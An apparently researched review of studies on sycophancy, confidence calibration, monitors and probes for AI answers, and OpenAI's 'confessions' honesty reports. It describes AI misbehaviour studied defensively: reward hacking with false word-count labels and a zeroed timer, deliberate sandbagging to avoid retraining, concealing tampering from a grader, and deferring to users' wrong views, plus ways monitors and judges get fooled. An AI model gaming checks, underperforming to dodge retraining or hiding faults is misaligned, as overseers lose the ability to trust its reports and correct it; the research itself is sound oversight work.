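Llama 3.3 70B appears in both studies, and its results depended heavily on the test. It agreed with 3.5% of wrong beliefs about trivia in Pandey's experiment, but in the other study it changed its answer on about 27% of the medical questions after a neutral request to reconsider. A low rate of sycophancy on trivia therefore doesn't show that a model will keep its answer on harder questions.

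### Training a model to agree

Both studies examine existing models. *Calibration Collapse Under Sycophancy Fine-Tuning* (Sahoo, 2026) bears more directly on calibration because it tests what happens when developers reward agreement, as reward models sometimes do by accident. Sahoo used GRPO to train Qwen3-8B on prompts that each contained a user's wrong answer to a trivia question. The model earned 1 point for agreeing, lost 1 for contradicting the user, and earned 0.2 for doing neither. It could also earn up to 0.5 extra for words such as "certainly" and "definitely".

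Sahoo compared this model with the original and with a version fine-tuned on correct trivia answers, using 1,000 MMLU questions.

| Version | Accuracy | ECE | 95% interval for ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 55.6% | 0.097 | 0.075 to 0.126 |
| Trained on correct answers | 53.9% | 0.099 | 0.081 to 0.130 |
| Trained to agree | 54.9% | 0.103 | 0.082 to 0.135 |

Despite the paper's title, calibration did not collapse. ECE rose by 0.006 compared with the original model, and a difference at least that large would occur about 38% of the time if training had no effect ($p = 0.38$). Sahoo acknowledges that the change isn't statistically significant but still describes a consistent trend towards worse calibration, which the data don't establish. After a standard correction fitted to 200 graded questions, the model trained to agree had an ECE of 0.042, compared with 0.037 for the version trained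 on correct answers and 0.060 for the original model.

The experiment also doesn't show that rewarding agreement is harmless. Sahoo doesn't report how often the model agreed with users after training, so the model may have learned little. Before training, it corrected the user in two of three sample conversations, and a model that rarely agrees gives reinforcement learning few examples of agreement to reward.

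Even successful training might not have changed these measurements, because Sahoo rewarded confident words but measured the probabilities of answer letters. The MMLU prompts also contained no user opinion, so this test would not have detected a model that became overconfident only when agreeing with a user.

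## What a monitor can learn from text and from other signals

Someone monitoring a commercial assistant often has only the text of one answer. Mason and Anand (2026) argue in *Epistemic Observability in Language Models* that no monitor limited to text can reliably tell a grounded answer from a plausible invention.

Researchers gave 200 questions to four open-weight models with 4 to 8 billion parameters (OLMo 3, Llama 3.1, Qwen3 and Mistral). Half the questions had answers, including 20 about odd but true facts, such as wombats' cube-shaped droppings. The other half asked about invented people, papers, events and citations, or about things nobody could know, so the right response was to decline.

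When asked, the models tended to state higher confidence in wrong answers than in right ones. The AUROC of their stated confidence was between 0.28 and 0.36, well below chance. Confidence was highest on plausible inventions, such as a syndrome with a made-up name. Meyer and colleagues, however, found that stated confidence separated right from wrong answers very well on TriviaQA, where every question has an answer.

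Mason and Anand recommend token entropy instead. It applies the entropy formula to the model's probabilities for the next token, not to its repeated answers, so it is close to zero when one token has nearly all the probability. Token entropy had an AUROC of 0.757 across the four models. An approximation based on the five most likely tokens had AUROCs between 0.65 and 0.88 on five other models, the largest with 671 billion parameters.

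The figure of 0.757 measures how well entropy separates answerable questions from unanswerable ones, not right answers from wrong ones, so it can't be compared directly with the 0.28 to 0.36 for stated confidence. For example, a model that declines to describe an invented syndrome has answered an unanswerable question correctly. Mason and Anand also describe inventions as having higher entropy in one figure and lower entropy in another, so anyone using the signal should first check its direction on graded answers.

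### The impossibility argument

The first part of the argument assumes that a model's response depends only on the question. Suppose a user asks what Dr Yamamoto's 2021 study concluded about mitochondrial decay. If the study exists, the model should give its conclusion, and if it doesn't, the model should decline. Mason and Anand call a model honest if it gives the required response with probability at least $1-\epsilon$. To be honest in both cases, the model's probabilities of giving the conclusion and of declining would have to add up to at least $2(1-\epsilon)$, which is more than 1 whenever $\epsilon$ is below 0.5.

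The arithmetic is correct, but a model only has to be honest in the actual world, which is where its training data come from. If the study exists, training can teach the model about it. The definition also counts "I don't know" as dishonest whenever an answer exists, so it requires knowledge as well as honesty.

The second part is more relevant to monitoring. It assumes a supervisor with a limited budget and a response $r$ that would cost too much to check. The supervisor then sees the same question and the same response whether $r$ is grounded (world $A$) or invented (world $B$). Since the reward $R$ depends only on what the supervisor sees,

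$$R(q, r, A) = R(q, r, B).$$

The reward therefore can't favour the grounded response, and training on it changes the model in the same way in both worlds. A second judge that reads only the first judge's output can't help, because it has no new information. Mason and Anand verified the proofs by computer, but acknowledge that this shows only that the conclusions follow from the premises.

Grounded and invented answers often look different, contrary to the paper's premise. In the paper's own data, answer length had an AUROC of 0.63, and combinations of text features reached as much as 0.70. The inverted confidence scores are also useful, because reversing a score changes its AUROC from $x$ to $1-x$, so 0.28 to 0.36 becomes 0.64 to 0.72. A monitor designed to account for the inversion could check the most confident answers first and do about as well as one using the best combination of text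 features.

In the argument, the supervisor also sees only one response and can't ask follow-up questions. A monitor that can repeat a question, as in the birthday case, can catch some made-up answers from text alone.

Most claims can be checked. Suppose an invention earns 1 point when nobody checks it, and declining earns 0. If the supervisor checks a random tenth of answers and deducts more than 9 points for each invention it finds, instead of awarding the point, inventing is worth less on average than declining. The theorem still holds for claims that would never be practical to check, but the proof doesn't rule out that a model might apply habits it learned on checkable questions to those claims too.

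Text can still be a weak signal. *Wrong with Confidence* (2026) examined hedges that models used without being asked about their confidence. Hedged answers were wrong 64.0% of the time and unhedged ones 40.2%, but hedging predicted errors with an AUROC of only 0.56, because three quarters of the wrong answers had no hedge. When a question left out what it was about, models usually guessed, and only 27 of the 471 answers they attempted stated an assumption or mentioned the missing context.

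### When a signal changes direction

A signal with a stable AUROC of 0.30 is as useful as one with 0.70, because a monitor can reverse its scores. The practical problem is a signal whose high values indicate correct answers on some tasks and errors on others. Mason and Anand found such a reversal with citations. Invented references had low entropy because a model can fluently produce text like "Smith et al., 2024", while real references had higher entropy because they required specific details.

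Suppose that on ordinary questions, 70% of wrong answers and 30% of right ones have high entropy, which gives an AUROC of 0.70, and that on citations the percentages are swapped, which gives an AUROC of 0.30. In an equal mix of the two tasks, with the same accuracy on each, half of the right answers and half of the wrong ones have high entropy, so the AUROC is 0.50. A monitor that used the same entropy rule for both tasks would do no better than chance, even though entropy is informative on each.

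A monitor should identify the task before relying on entropy. For citations, Mason and Anand ignored entropy and looked up whether the source existed. Refusals also need separate treatment because a firm "I don't know" has low entropy, just like a confident right answer. As models learn to decline more often, entropy will become less useful unless the monitor sets refusals aside.

### How many errors each check finds

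Mason and Anand also measured how much accuracy improved when a monitor checked 10%, 20% or 30% of the 800 answers. Without checks, 75.8% were right, which leaves about 194 errors. The table shows the share of errors found, calculated from their results by assuming that every error found counts as corrected. The column for random checks is not from the paper.

| Answers checked | Random | By length | By entropy | Entropy plus citation lookup |
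|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | 14% | 24% | 22% |
| 20% | 20% | 29% | 45% | 49% |
| 30% | 30% | 49% | 60% | 66% |

With entropy, the first 80 checks found about 47 errors, the next 80 about 40 and the third 80 about 28. The yield falls because the monitor has already checked the most suspicious answers. Another check is worthwhile if

$$P(\text{error}) \times \text{cost of a missed error} > \text{cost of a check}.$$

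In the first batch, 59% of the checked answers were wrong, so checking was worthwhile if missing an error was more than 1.7 times as bad as doing a check. In the third batch, the threshold was about 2.9 times. About 14% of the answers left unchecked after that batch were wrong, so checking them at random would be worthwhile only if missing an error was more than about seven times as bad as doing a check. A medical service might keep checking at that point, while a brainstorming tool might not check any answers at all.

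Entropy's advantage over text may be smaller than it appears in the table. The text-based monitor used only length, although combinations of text features did better. Mason and Anand also balanced the test set so that right and wrong answers within each category had similar lengths. This avoids rewarding an accidental pattern but makes length less useful. Half the questions were unanswerable, which is unlikely in ordinary use, so a developer would need to measure the yields again on real traffic.

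Recording entropy added only about 2.4% overhead to generating an answer. The larger obstacle is that many providers of commercial reasoning models don't release token probabilities. Mason and Anand also consider giving the model a separate verification output with its own reward, as OpenAI has done with honesty reports, but they note that a report in words is still text.

### Language-model judges as an audience

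Many monitors are language models that judge whether an answer is acceptable. An answer's tone can affect their judgment, just as it can affect a person's. *Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?* (2024) tested this with a benchmark called EMBER, using five models that are now old.

In the first of two tests, the judge received a question, a reference answer and a response from GPT-4 or New Bing, and classified the response as correct or incorrect. The researchers used GPT-4o to add hedges such as "I'm not sure" or emphatic phrases such as "very confidently" to the responses without changing their content. The table shows how often each judge accepted the 844 correct answers from GPT-4.

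| Judge | Plain | Emphatic | Hedged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 95.0% | 90.1% | 47.8% |
| Llama 3 70B | 94.8% | 94.4% | 91.8% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 82.6% | 77.9% | 77.4% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 86.5% | 86.5% | 88.5% |
| GPT-4o | 92.7% | 91.2% | 73.7% |

Hedging lowered acceptance for four of the five judges, though by very different amounts. It made GPT-4o reject about a fifth of the correct answers it had previously accepted. The judges had the reference answer, so the hedge added no information about whether the response matched it.

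Hedging also made judges reject more wrong answers. Llama 3 8B rejected 46.8% of GPT-4's wrong answers when they were worded plainly and 87.2% when they were hedged. But it rejected hedged answers whether they were right or wrong, so the increase doesn't show better monitoring. Raising the standard for every answer would be a safer way to make a judge stricter.

In the second test, judges chose between a right and a wrong response to an instruction. GPT-4o chose correctly 93.3% of the time when both responses were plain and 88.3% when only the right one was hedged. Llama 3 8B's accuracy fell from 77.0% to 46.8%. Every judge was more accurate when only the wrong response was emphatic, so emphasis did not help a response either.

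Wording barely affected the judgments of people who had the reference answers. Three groups of three people judged the same 100 responses, with each group seeing one version, and their accuracy was 87.3% for plain and emphatic wording and 87.0% for hedged wording. This is consistent with evidence that human raters dislike hedges when they compare responses for training data, because those raters usually have no answer key and may rely more on tone.

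The largest reversal came when the judge, Llama 3 70B, compared responses from GPT-4o and GPT-3.5 Turbo without being told whether either was right. It preferred GPT-4o's responses 58.6% of the time in plain wording but only 22.8% after the researchers added hedges. These hedges were unrelated to whether GPT-4o was right, though some penalty could still be reasonable because *Wrong with Confidence* found that a hedge can be evidence that an answer is wrong.

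Newer tests suggest the problem has not gone away. *I Think, Therefore I Am Under-Qualified?* (2025) had language models score job interviews in which candidates gave equivalent answers in a confident or a hedged style, and the models consistently scored the confident style higher. Fein and colleagues' reward models are also biased against hedging. *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (2026) ran twelve bias tests on judges and counted how many verdicts in 100 changed beyond what chance would explain. The count was 9.7 for the median judge from 2026, 8.7 for GPT-4o and 14.0 for GPT-3.5 Turbo. These averages cover many kinds of bias, so they don't measure sensitivity to hedging, but they give no reason to assume that a newer judge is less easily swayed.

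If developers train a model to satisfy a judge like these, the model can get better verdicts by dropping its hedges. Developers can guard against this by removing hedges and confidence statements before passing the answer to the judge, much as PPO-C removes the confidence statement before scoring a response. The monitor can then use the hedges as a separate signal, weighted using graded answers.

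### Detecting deference from activations

A monitor with access to a model's activations can try to detect when the model is giving in to the user. *The Hypocrisy Gap* (Shiromani, Chaudhury and Kunda, 2026) compares how a model represents a fact under neutral questioning with how it represents its own explanation under pressure.

They first asked the model whether various claims were true and trained a probe to separate true claims from false ones. The probe read the output of a sparse autoencoder, a tool that converts activations into a large set of features, few of which are active at once. Then a user suggested a wrong answer, and the model had to explain whether the user was right. The score is

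$$H = T - F,$$

where $T$ is the probe's reading for the true claim under neutral questioning and $F$ is its average reading over the explanation, both standardized. A large gap means that the explanation looks less truthful than the neutral reading.

| Model | AUROC of the gap | 5th to 95th percentile | AUROC of the baseline | Baseline reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2B | 0.731 | 0.685 to 0.776 | 0.421 | 0.579 |
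| Qwen3 1.7B | 0.549 | 0.486 to 0.614 | 0.453 | 0.547 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.587 | 0.520 to 0.647 | 0.499 | 0.501 |

The baseline is the log-probability of the verdict that the user is correct minus that of the opposite verdict, measured before the explanation. Shiromani and colleagues report that their method beats it on every model. But the last column, which is not from the paper, shows that reversing the baseline's sign would make it about as good as the new method on Qwen. The result for Gemma is more convincing. The study had 51 to 400 usable examples per model, and the probe may have learned something specific to its prompts.

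Duszenko, Kazienko and Kocoń (2026), in *Sycophantic Anchors*, looked for the sentence at which a reasoning model gives in to a user's wrong suggestion. They used science questions that each model usually answered correctly when asked neutrally. The user talked about personal worries for several turns, then suggested a wrong answer. In one case, the user's grandmother had lost her village to a tsunami, and the model cited this as a reason for choosing an answer about tidal waves.

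To measure the effect of sentence $s_k$, they had the model complete its reasoning 20 times from just before the sentence and 20 times from just after it:

$$\text{Importance}(s_k) = \text{accuracy before } s_k - \text{accuracy after } s_k.$$

A sentence was a "sycophantic anchor" if it lowered accuracy by at least 50 percentage points, and a correct-reasoning anchor if it raised accuracy by at least that much. Probes distinguished the two kinds with a balanced accuracy of 74% to 85% in four models. Balanced accuracy is the average of the accuracies on the two classes, so chance is 50%.

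Live monitoring is harder because most sentences are neither kind of anchor. Balanced accuracy for distinguishing anchors from neutral sentences was 73% to 78%. Suppose a probe classifies 77.5% of both anchors and neutral sentences correctly. If one sentence in five is an anchor, 46% of the probe's alarms are correct. If one in 50 is an anchor, that falls to about 7%. An alarm could still be enough reason to ask the question again, but it wouldn't justify rejecting the answer.

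Text sometimes did as well as activations. For the Llama model, the activation probe was 15.2% more accurate than a classifier based on word frequencies, but for a Falcon model the classifier was 8.7% more accurate. At the end of the prompt, before any reasoning, the probes were 55% to 68% accurate. Duszenko and colleagues conclude that sycophancy builds up during the reasoning. If so, a monitor that reads only the prompt will miss much of it, though 68% is well above chance.

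In *MONICA*, Hu, Yang and colleagues (2025) built a monitor that works while the model is reasoning. They had a language model extract passages that favoured the user's wrong answer, such as "The user says C, so I will go with C", and trained probes to recognize them. The probes were over 80% accurate at the better layers of Qwen3-4B. The test passages were extracted in the same way as the training passages, so this accuracy may partly reflect how well the probes recognize such wording.

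When the monitor's score passes a threshold, MONICA steers the model's activations away from sycophancy. When users suggested an answer directly, MONICA had the highest accuracy of five methods on all three question sets, averaged over three models. But it never had the lowest rate of choosing the suggested wrong answer, and on the AIME maths problems its rate was the highest, at 13.7%, compared with 4.6% for a majority vote. MONICA used much less compute than the vote, which required five complete answers to every question.

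How well a probe detects sycophancy also depends on the kind of sycophancy in its training data. *Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs* (2026) trained separate probes for deference on facts and deference on opinions. Each probe had an AUROC above 0.90 on the kind it was trained on. On the other kind, the AUROC fell by 0.06 or 0.07 in a Gemma model and by 0.22 to 0.30 in a Llama model. Training on both kinds removed this drop. *Do Linear Probes Generalize Better in Persona Coordinates?* (2026) found that probes transferred better between datasets when they used directions derived from contrasting personas.

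*The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) found that probes trained on sycophancy in Llama 3.3 70B failed on several ordinary kinds of truth and falsehood. Sycophancy probes transferred better in base models than in chat models, which suggests that post-training makes sycophancy more distinct from other falsehood. A probe trained on one unusual kind of lying had an AUROC of about 0.28 on the ordinary kinds, below the 0.5 expected by chance, so a signal from activations can also reverse between tasks.

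### Measuring correctness and audience effect separately

These results support giving each answer two scores. The first estimates how likely the answer is to be right, using agreement between samples, token probabilities, a probe or stated confidence. This estimate is then corrected using graded answers. The second score measures how much the model's confidence depends on what the user wants to hear.

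The second score requires asking the question again with the user expressing a different view. *SWAY* (2026) measures sycophancy this way, reversing the user's stance while keeping the facts the same, so new facts can't explain a change in the model's confidence.

Take two yes-no questions that a model answers "yes". The table shows its confidence in "yes" in three versions of the prompt.

| | No user view | User says yes | User says no | Average |
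|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer 1 | 90% | 98% | 22% | 70% |
| Answer 2 | 70% | 73% | 67% | 70% |

The model is nearly sure of Answer 1 until a user disagrees, and then it switches to "no". It is only moderately sure of Answer 2, regardless of who is asking. A monitor that averaged the three numbers would treat the two answers alike.

Some movement is justified, because the user's view is evidence. If users are right 60% of the time, Bayes' rule allows confidence in Answer 1 to range from 86% to 93%, and confidence in Answer 2 from 61% to 78%. Let $L_+$ and $L_-$ be the log-odds of "yes" when the user says yes and when the user says no, and let $u$ be how often users are right. One possible score is

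$$A = L_+ - L_- - 2\ln\frac{u}{1-u}.$$

Answer 1 scores about 4.3, a very large audience effect. Answer 2 scores about −0.5, which means the model gave the user's view slightly too little weight. A user would have to be right 97% of the time to justify the fall from 90% to 22%.

For Answer 2, the monitor should look up the fact or ask an expert, because removing the opinion from the prompt wouldn't supply the missing knowledge. For Answer 1, it can return the answer the model gives when the prompt contains no opinion. More research on that question wouldn't stop the model from deferring to the next user's opinion.

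Training can also reduce one kind of sycophancy more than another. *Pressure, What Pressure?* (2026) used a reward with a separate component aimed at social pressure. Across five models, this reduced sycophancy when the user suggested an answer in advance by 15 to 17 percentage points, but giving way when the user questioned an answer afterwards fell by only 0 to 4 points. A developer who had measured only overall accuracy would not know which kind remained.

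### Objections to a second score

The formula for $A$ requires a value for $u$, which a monitor rarely knows because a user's reliability varies from person to person and from question to question. A patient describing a symptom, for example, is much more reliable than a stranger guessing at a diagnosis. Atwell and colleagues' third-party control avoids estimating $u$, but only if the user is no better informed than the third party. A developer who trained the first two terms of $A$ to cancel would get a model that ignores valid corrections.

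The two scores also overlap. Models defer more readily when they are uncertain, so a low correctness score already predicts some deference. The second score still adds information, because most of the switching in Guo and colleagues' study occurred on questions that agreement between samples would have marked as safe.

A low audience effect doesn't mean that an answer is right, because a model can give every user the same wrong answer. A monitor only has to decide whether to check an answer, so it should combine every available signal, including sensitivity to the user, into one estimate of the chance of error. It should also keep the separate scores, because the person who does the check still needs to know what to look for.

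A more practical objection is that the test requires many extra requests. If the original conversation supplies one version of the prompt, testing 1,000 answers takes 2,000 more requests, and repeated sampling multiplies that number. Limiting the test to conversations in which the user has expressed a view would reduce it. If there were 200 of these, the test would take 400 requests. A monitor could reduce the number further by first asking once without the user's opinion and continuing only if the answer changes, but it would then miss changes in confidence that leave the answer the same.

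Small differences are also hard to interpret. In Meyer and colleagues' experiment, rewording the question about confidence moved the scores by a similar amount, so a five-point shift after changing the user's stated opinion may be noise. In a long conversation, editing the last message may not remove the user's view. For example, the user who mentioned the tsunami had already shown which answer would be welcome.

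Activation detectors don't need the extra requests, but most current ones are too weak to replace those requests, and the better ones may fail on kinds of deference outside their training data. For now, they are probably most useful for choosing which conversations to test again.

None of these studies compared a monitor using both scores with one using correctness alone under the same budget. A fair test would use graded questions from conversations in which users express right and wrong views, count the extra requests toward the budget, and measure how many errors each monitor finds and corrects. If using the second score caught no more errors than spending the same money on extra samples or checks, the score would be useful for diagnosis but not for everyday monitoring.

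## OpenAI's separate honesty report

A developer can train a model to report its own failures instead of testing it from outside. In December 2025, Manas Joglekar and colleagues at OpenAI published a method for this called "confessions". After answering, the model writes a separate report on how well its answer followed its instructions, and training rewards that report only for honesty.

The researchers tried the method on a version of GPT-5 Thinking, then OpenAI's flagship reasoning model. As OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes, the model first answers a request as usual. A system message, which is an instruction from the developer rather than the user, then asks for a confession. In it, the model lists the explicit and implicit instructions that its answer should have followed, explains whether the answer followed each one, and notes anything ambiguous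 or that required a difficult judgement. A separate reward model grades the confession for completeness and accuracy. This grade doesn't affect the reward for the answer, so admitting a failure doesn't lower that reward.

According to ML Safety Newsletter's *Training LLMs for Honesty via Confessions*, the researchers trained the model on confessions 25% of the time and on ordinary tasks the rest.

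In one example, a user asked for a letter whose sentences alternated between 12 and 18 words. The task was hard for the model, so it wrote "(12)" or "(18)" after each sentence, whether or not the count was right. A grader that is bad at counting might accept the labels as correct. Adding such labels is reward hacking, which means getting a high score without doing the task properly. In its confession, the model mentioned the labels and wrote that it had not met the word counts.

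Ma and colleagues' DCPO also rewards confidence separately from the answer, but it requires an answer key. The confession grader receives the request, the answer and the confession, but not the model's private reasoning. Because the grader needs no answer key, developers can use the method on ordinary requests, which have no single correct answer.

### Why admitting a failure might pay

Suppose a model has broken an instruction and can either admit it or deny it. Let $v$ be the chance that the grader accepts a true admission, $h$ the chance that it accepts a false denial, and $a$ the reward that the answer loses if the model admits the failure. If an accepted confession earns 1 point, admitting the failure pays when

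$$v - a > h.$$

With a single reward for everything, $a$ could be large, because reward models tend to give lower scores to answers that express doubt. Kalai and colleagues also argue that scoring by accuracy alone favours guessing over admitting ignorance. Separating the rewards makes $a$ zero, so $v$ only has to be greater than $h$.

*Why We Are Excited About Confessions* (Barak, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a hard programming problem. An honest attempt has a 10% chance of passing the tests, and a trick has a 50% chance of fooling the grader, so the trick earns more reward on average. A false confession might also fool its grader half the time, but an honest one earns more if the grader accepts it more often than that. The researchers expect this will usually happen, because a model can show how it cheated much more easily than it can solve the problem. Checking a fault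 that the model has pointed out is also easier than searching the whole answer for faults.

Barak has compared the method to a tip line where people can incriminate themselves, collect the reward and avoid jail. The method shouldn't encourage misbehavior, because an honest report of success also earns the reward, and the reward for confessing doesn't reinforce the answer that came before it.

Although the answer and the confession are rewarded separately, the same weights produce both. If the model learns to sound sure in one, it could still sound sure in the other.

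The OpenAI researchers tested the incentive argument on word-count tasks, using a deliberately weak grader for both the answers and the confessions. As the model learned to add false labels, the grader got worse at recognizing failed answers. Over the same period the confessions improved, until the model admitted nearly 100% of its failures. The grader couldn't count well, but it could apparently confirm a miscount once the confession pointed it out.

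This is good evidence that a confession can stay honest while the answer gets more misleading. It is weaker evidence that the separate reward kept the confession honest, because the researchers didn't train a second model on the same tasks without that reward. Another possible explanation is that a model gets better at describing a trick as it learns it.

### How often the model admitted its failures

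The main evaluation used 12 sets of tests designed to make the model misbehave. The news article *Teaching Models to Tell the Truth* reports that in 11 of them, the model confessed at least half the time when it had misbehaved. Slashdot's *OpenAI Has Trained Its LLM To Confess To Bad Behavior*, which quotes a report from MIT Technology Review, describes two of the tests. One asked for code that would solve a maths problem in nanoseconds, which is impossible. The model set the code's timer to zero, then admitted it. In the other, the model learned that scoring above 50% on ten arithmetic questions would lead to retraining. It deliberately got five wrong, then confessed.

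The chance that the model failed and didn't confess averaged 4.4% across the tests. The share of failures that went unreported is a different figure, which depends on how often the model failed. If it failed on half the tasks, it would have left 8.8% of its failures unreported. If it failed on a tenth of them, it would have left 44% unreported.

The results for factual errors allow a more useful calculation. *Teaching Models to Tell the Truth* gives these shares of all responses across five hallucination tests:

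| | Confessed to a hallucination | Did not confess |
|---|---|---|
| Hallucinated | 39.2% | 2.9% |
| Did not hallucinate | 11.0% | 42.2% |

The model confessed to 93% of its hallucinations, but it also confessed to hallucinating in 21% of the responses where it hadn't. Treated as a yes-or-no signal, the confessions had an AUROC of about 0.86. These figures are approximate because the four shares of responses (hallucinated or not, confessed or not) add up to only 95.3%. If all the missing responses were hallucinations the model didn't confess to, it would have confessed to 84% of its hallucinations, and the AUROC would be about 0.82.

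That is good discrimination, but the tests made hallucinations unusually common. If only 5% of answers in ordinary traffic contained a hallucination, and the rates of true and false confessions stayed the same, the model would confess on about 24% of answers, and only one confession in five would be correct. The answers with confessions would still include 93% of the hallucinations, so a monitor could ignore the rest, about three quarters of the traffic.

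### What a confession doesn't say about confidence

Neither OpenAI's announcement nor the January follow-up gives a calibration figure for confessions. One would be hard to calculate because a confession contains a verdict on whether the model followed an instruction, but no probability. If the grader only marks that verdict right or wrong, the model scores best by confessing whenever failure is more likely than not. Answers with a 5% and a 45% chance of failure would then both get the verdict "complied".

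The list of uncertainties could show the difference between these two answers, but only in words. OpenAI's format also includes an overall grade from 1 to 7, but a 5 may mean that the answer mostly followed its instructions rather than that it probably followed all of them.

A developer could instead ask for a probability and score it as RLCR does, but that would require graded answers, and confessions are appealing in large part because they don't require them.

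### What training changed

Barak and colleagues compared confessions before and after a newer, somewhat improved version of the training. For each test, a separate judge model checked for the bad behaviour that the test was designed to produce. When that behaviour had occurred, training made the model more likely to say that it had broken an instruction and less likely to say that it was unsure. When it hadn't occurred, training made little difference, because the model had rarely claimed to have broken an instruction even before training. Training therefore seems to have improved discrimination, since false confessions would have risen by a similar amount if it had only made the model more willing to confess.

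The size of the improvement is less clear. ML Safety Newsletter describes the trained model as much more likely to confess than the default one, but the OpenAI researchers say that GPT-5 Thinking already confessed quite well without training and that light training brought some improvement.

The researchers also reviewed the failures that the model hadn't reported. Almost all came from confusion, such as an ambiguous instruction or a mistake the model hadn't noticed. A similar review of the model before training found no deliberate omissions either, so the training can't have improved these results by stopping the model from hiding failures. It may have made the confessions more thorough, which would still help a monitor. The researchers noticed that the grader tended to prefer longer confessions, and a longer confession is more likely to mention the right fault.

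A fair test of honesty would need a situation where the untrained model lies in its confession. These tests pushed the model to misbehave in its answer but gave it little reason to lie about the misbehavior afterwards.

### Hidden failures and unnoticed ones

A model can leave a failure out of its confession because it is hiding the failure or because it doesn't know about it. *The MASK Benchmark* (2025) draws a similar distinction by comparing what a model says it believes with what it says under pressure to lie. The model is dishonest only if it contradicts its own belief, so sincerely repeating a false belief counts as an error.

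Confession training is meant to expose failures that a model would otherwise hide. In the birthday case, if the model's internal signals showed that it was guessing when it answered "15 June", an honest confession would reveal the guess. If the model instead had a strong, mistaken association between the person and that date, it would honestly but wrongly report that it had followed the instruction to answer only if it knew. Rewarding honesty doesn't give the model the knowledge it would need to recognize that mistake.

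The hallucination results suggest that many factual errors are closer to the first case, since the model confessed to most of them when asked. This fits Kumaran and colleagues' finding that a model can store a confidence estimate before anyone asks for it. But questions about obscure facts may also lower a model's confidence in any answer it gives, which would explain some of the false confessions.

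Models miss some of their failures only because they didn't check. An independent researcher repeated the word-count experiment with small open-weight models and had them number every word before writing the confession. This removed most of the incorrect confessions, and larger models were more likely to count the words without being told. For errors like these, giving the model time to check its work may help more than further honesty training.

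### The grader as an audience

Because the grader decides the reward, the model has a new incentive to write whatever the grader will approve. Readers raised this problem when Barak, Wu and colleagues posted their follow-up on an online forum. One worried that a model could learn to write what a human would conclude from the visible evidence, instead of what its own information supports. The two strategies earn the same reward whenever the grader can see the truth, but writing what a human would conclude earns more when the evidence is misleading.

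One of the researchers replied that this strategy is safe only for a model that predicts the grader almost perfectly. If the grader might detect a false denial, admitting the failure is safer, because a grader is unlikely to reject a confession that comes with evidence. OpenAI is also exploring graders with more computing time than the model they grade.

The reader then gave an example where concealment still scores better than honesty. Suppose a model has subtly tampered with a measurement. It can confess to a few trivial faults and leave the tampering out. The grader has a 0.1% chance of noticing the tampering on its own and a 5% chance of misunderstanding an honest explanation and marking it inaccurate. If a rejected confession loses 1 point, the expected loss is 0.05 points for honesty and 0.001 for concealment. Honesty would score better only if the penalty for getting caught were more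 than 50 points.

The researcher said OpenAI was adding a heavy penalty for leaving out any tampering. The example shows how heavy that penalty might have to be when the grader is unlikely to notice. The reader suggested a bonus for the worst fault the model accurately confesses. Here, a bonus of about 0.05 points would be enough, because the model would receive it 95% of the time. But a bonus for serious faults might also encourage the model to exaggerate, and the grader would have to recognize that too.

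The argument for confessions is strongest when the grader can verify a fault once someone points it out, as with a word count or a timer set to zero. But a vague explanation of why a medical answer might be wrong may be as hard to check as the answer, and the argument is weakest when the grader can't confirm the fault even after it is pointed out.

*ML Safety Newsletter* warns that monitoring tools such as confessions may stop working if developers train against the behaviour they reveal. If a developer penalized answers whenever the model confessed, $a$ would no longer be zero, and the model would again have an incentive to conceal failures.

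### Pressure on the model to look compliant

The small-scale replication directly tested whether an audience changes confessions. The researcher trained Qwen3-8B for 100 steps on the word-count task and used a word-counting program to judge whether each confession was accurate. Confessions became more accurate during training, but only 10% of the answers had the right word counts by the end. The prompt asked for a count after each sentence, so labeling sentences with false counts wasn't a trick that the model had discovered. Because the program was accurate, the experiment couldn't test whether a model would learn to fool its grader.

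The researcher then added different system messages before the task. One mentioned a reviewer who liked confident answers that met the requirements, and another warned that failed answers would count against the model's score. The model's confessions stayed honest with both messages. But when a message told the model to claim full compliance regardless of the truth, it admitted only about 3% of its failures.

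The model therefore stayed honest when given a hint about what the reviewer wanted, but not when directly ordered to lie. This is encouraging about mild audience effects, though it comes from one small model and one task. The order to lie also raises the question of who controls the system message. Barak and colleagues discussed the reverse risk, that a user could fake a request for a confession to extract information the model is supposed to withhold. One of them said a deployed model would need training to accept such requests only from a real system message.

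### What the model did and why

Confession training worsened results on one test of sandbagging, or deliberately performing badly. In most of the unreported cases, the confession included the fact that the model had given wrong answers but omitted the reason, which was to avoid the consequences of a high score. One of the researchers agreed that confessions are currently better at revealing what a model did than why.

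This matters for audience effects because they concern what caused an answer. A model that changes a correct answer after a user objects may truthfully confess that its final answer is wrong without mentioning the user's influence, and it may not have access to that cause. The researcher pointed out that the usual way to establish a cause is to change the prompt and see whether the behaviour changes, which is also how one would measure the second score proposed for monitors.

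Barak and colleagues found some support for this limit when they gave a monitor either the model's confession or its chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before answering. Several of the tests measured whether a hint or bias in the prompt had influenced the model. In many cases, the monitor did worse with the confession than with the chain of thought, although confessions improved the results in others. Confessions still work when the model answers without writing any reasoning, but their fixed format may miss problems that nobody thought to ask about.

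### Whether honesty carries over

Developers can train a model only on failures they know how to produce, so confessions also need to work on other kinds of failure. OpenAI's tests differed from the training tasks, which suggests that the training generalizes somewhat. In *Spilling the Beans* (2025), researchers trained models to admit factual mistakes on simple questions. According to *Split Personality Training* (2026), the models then also became more likely to admit to hidden objectives in adversarial tests.

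That success seems to depend on the model having some dishonesty to correct. *Spilling the Beans* also trained its models to give false answers half the time. Without this step, training them to give honest reports had almost no effect on later tests. The untrained model already admitted its mistakes on these questions, so it had little to learn from the honest examples.

In related work, researchers at Anthropic found that general honesty training raised the average rate of honest replies from 27% to 52% across five tests, three of which used models that had been trained to lie. They also trained a separate output channel, much like a confession, that they rewarded only for honesty. It did no better than the general training, and the model told the same lies in the separate channel as in its ordinary answers.

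This is the most direct evidence against relying on a separate reward alone. It doesn't refute OpenAI's method, which used reinforcement learning on a stronger model and applied confessions across its ordinary training tasks. But OpenAI's tests included no confessions with deliberate lies, so we can't tell from them whether its separate channel would have avoided the problem.

Carry-over can also differ between models. *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (2026) asked censored models, which withhold or falsify information, to judge whether their own responses were truthful. General honesty training improved these judgments in an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model but not in a 32-billion-parameter one.

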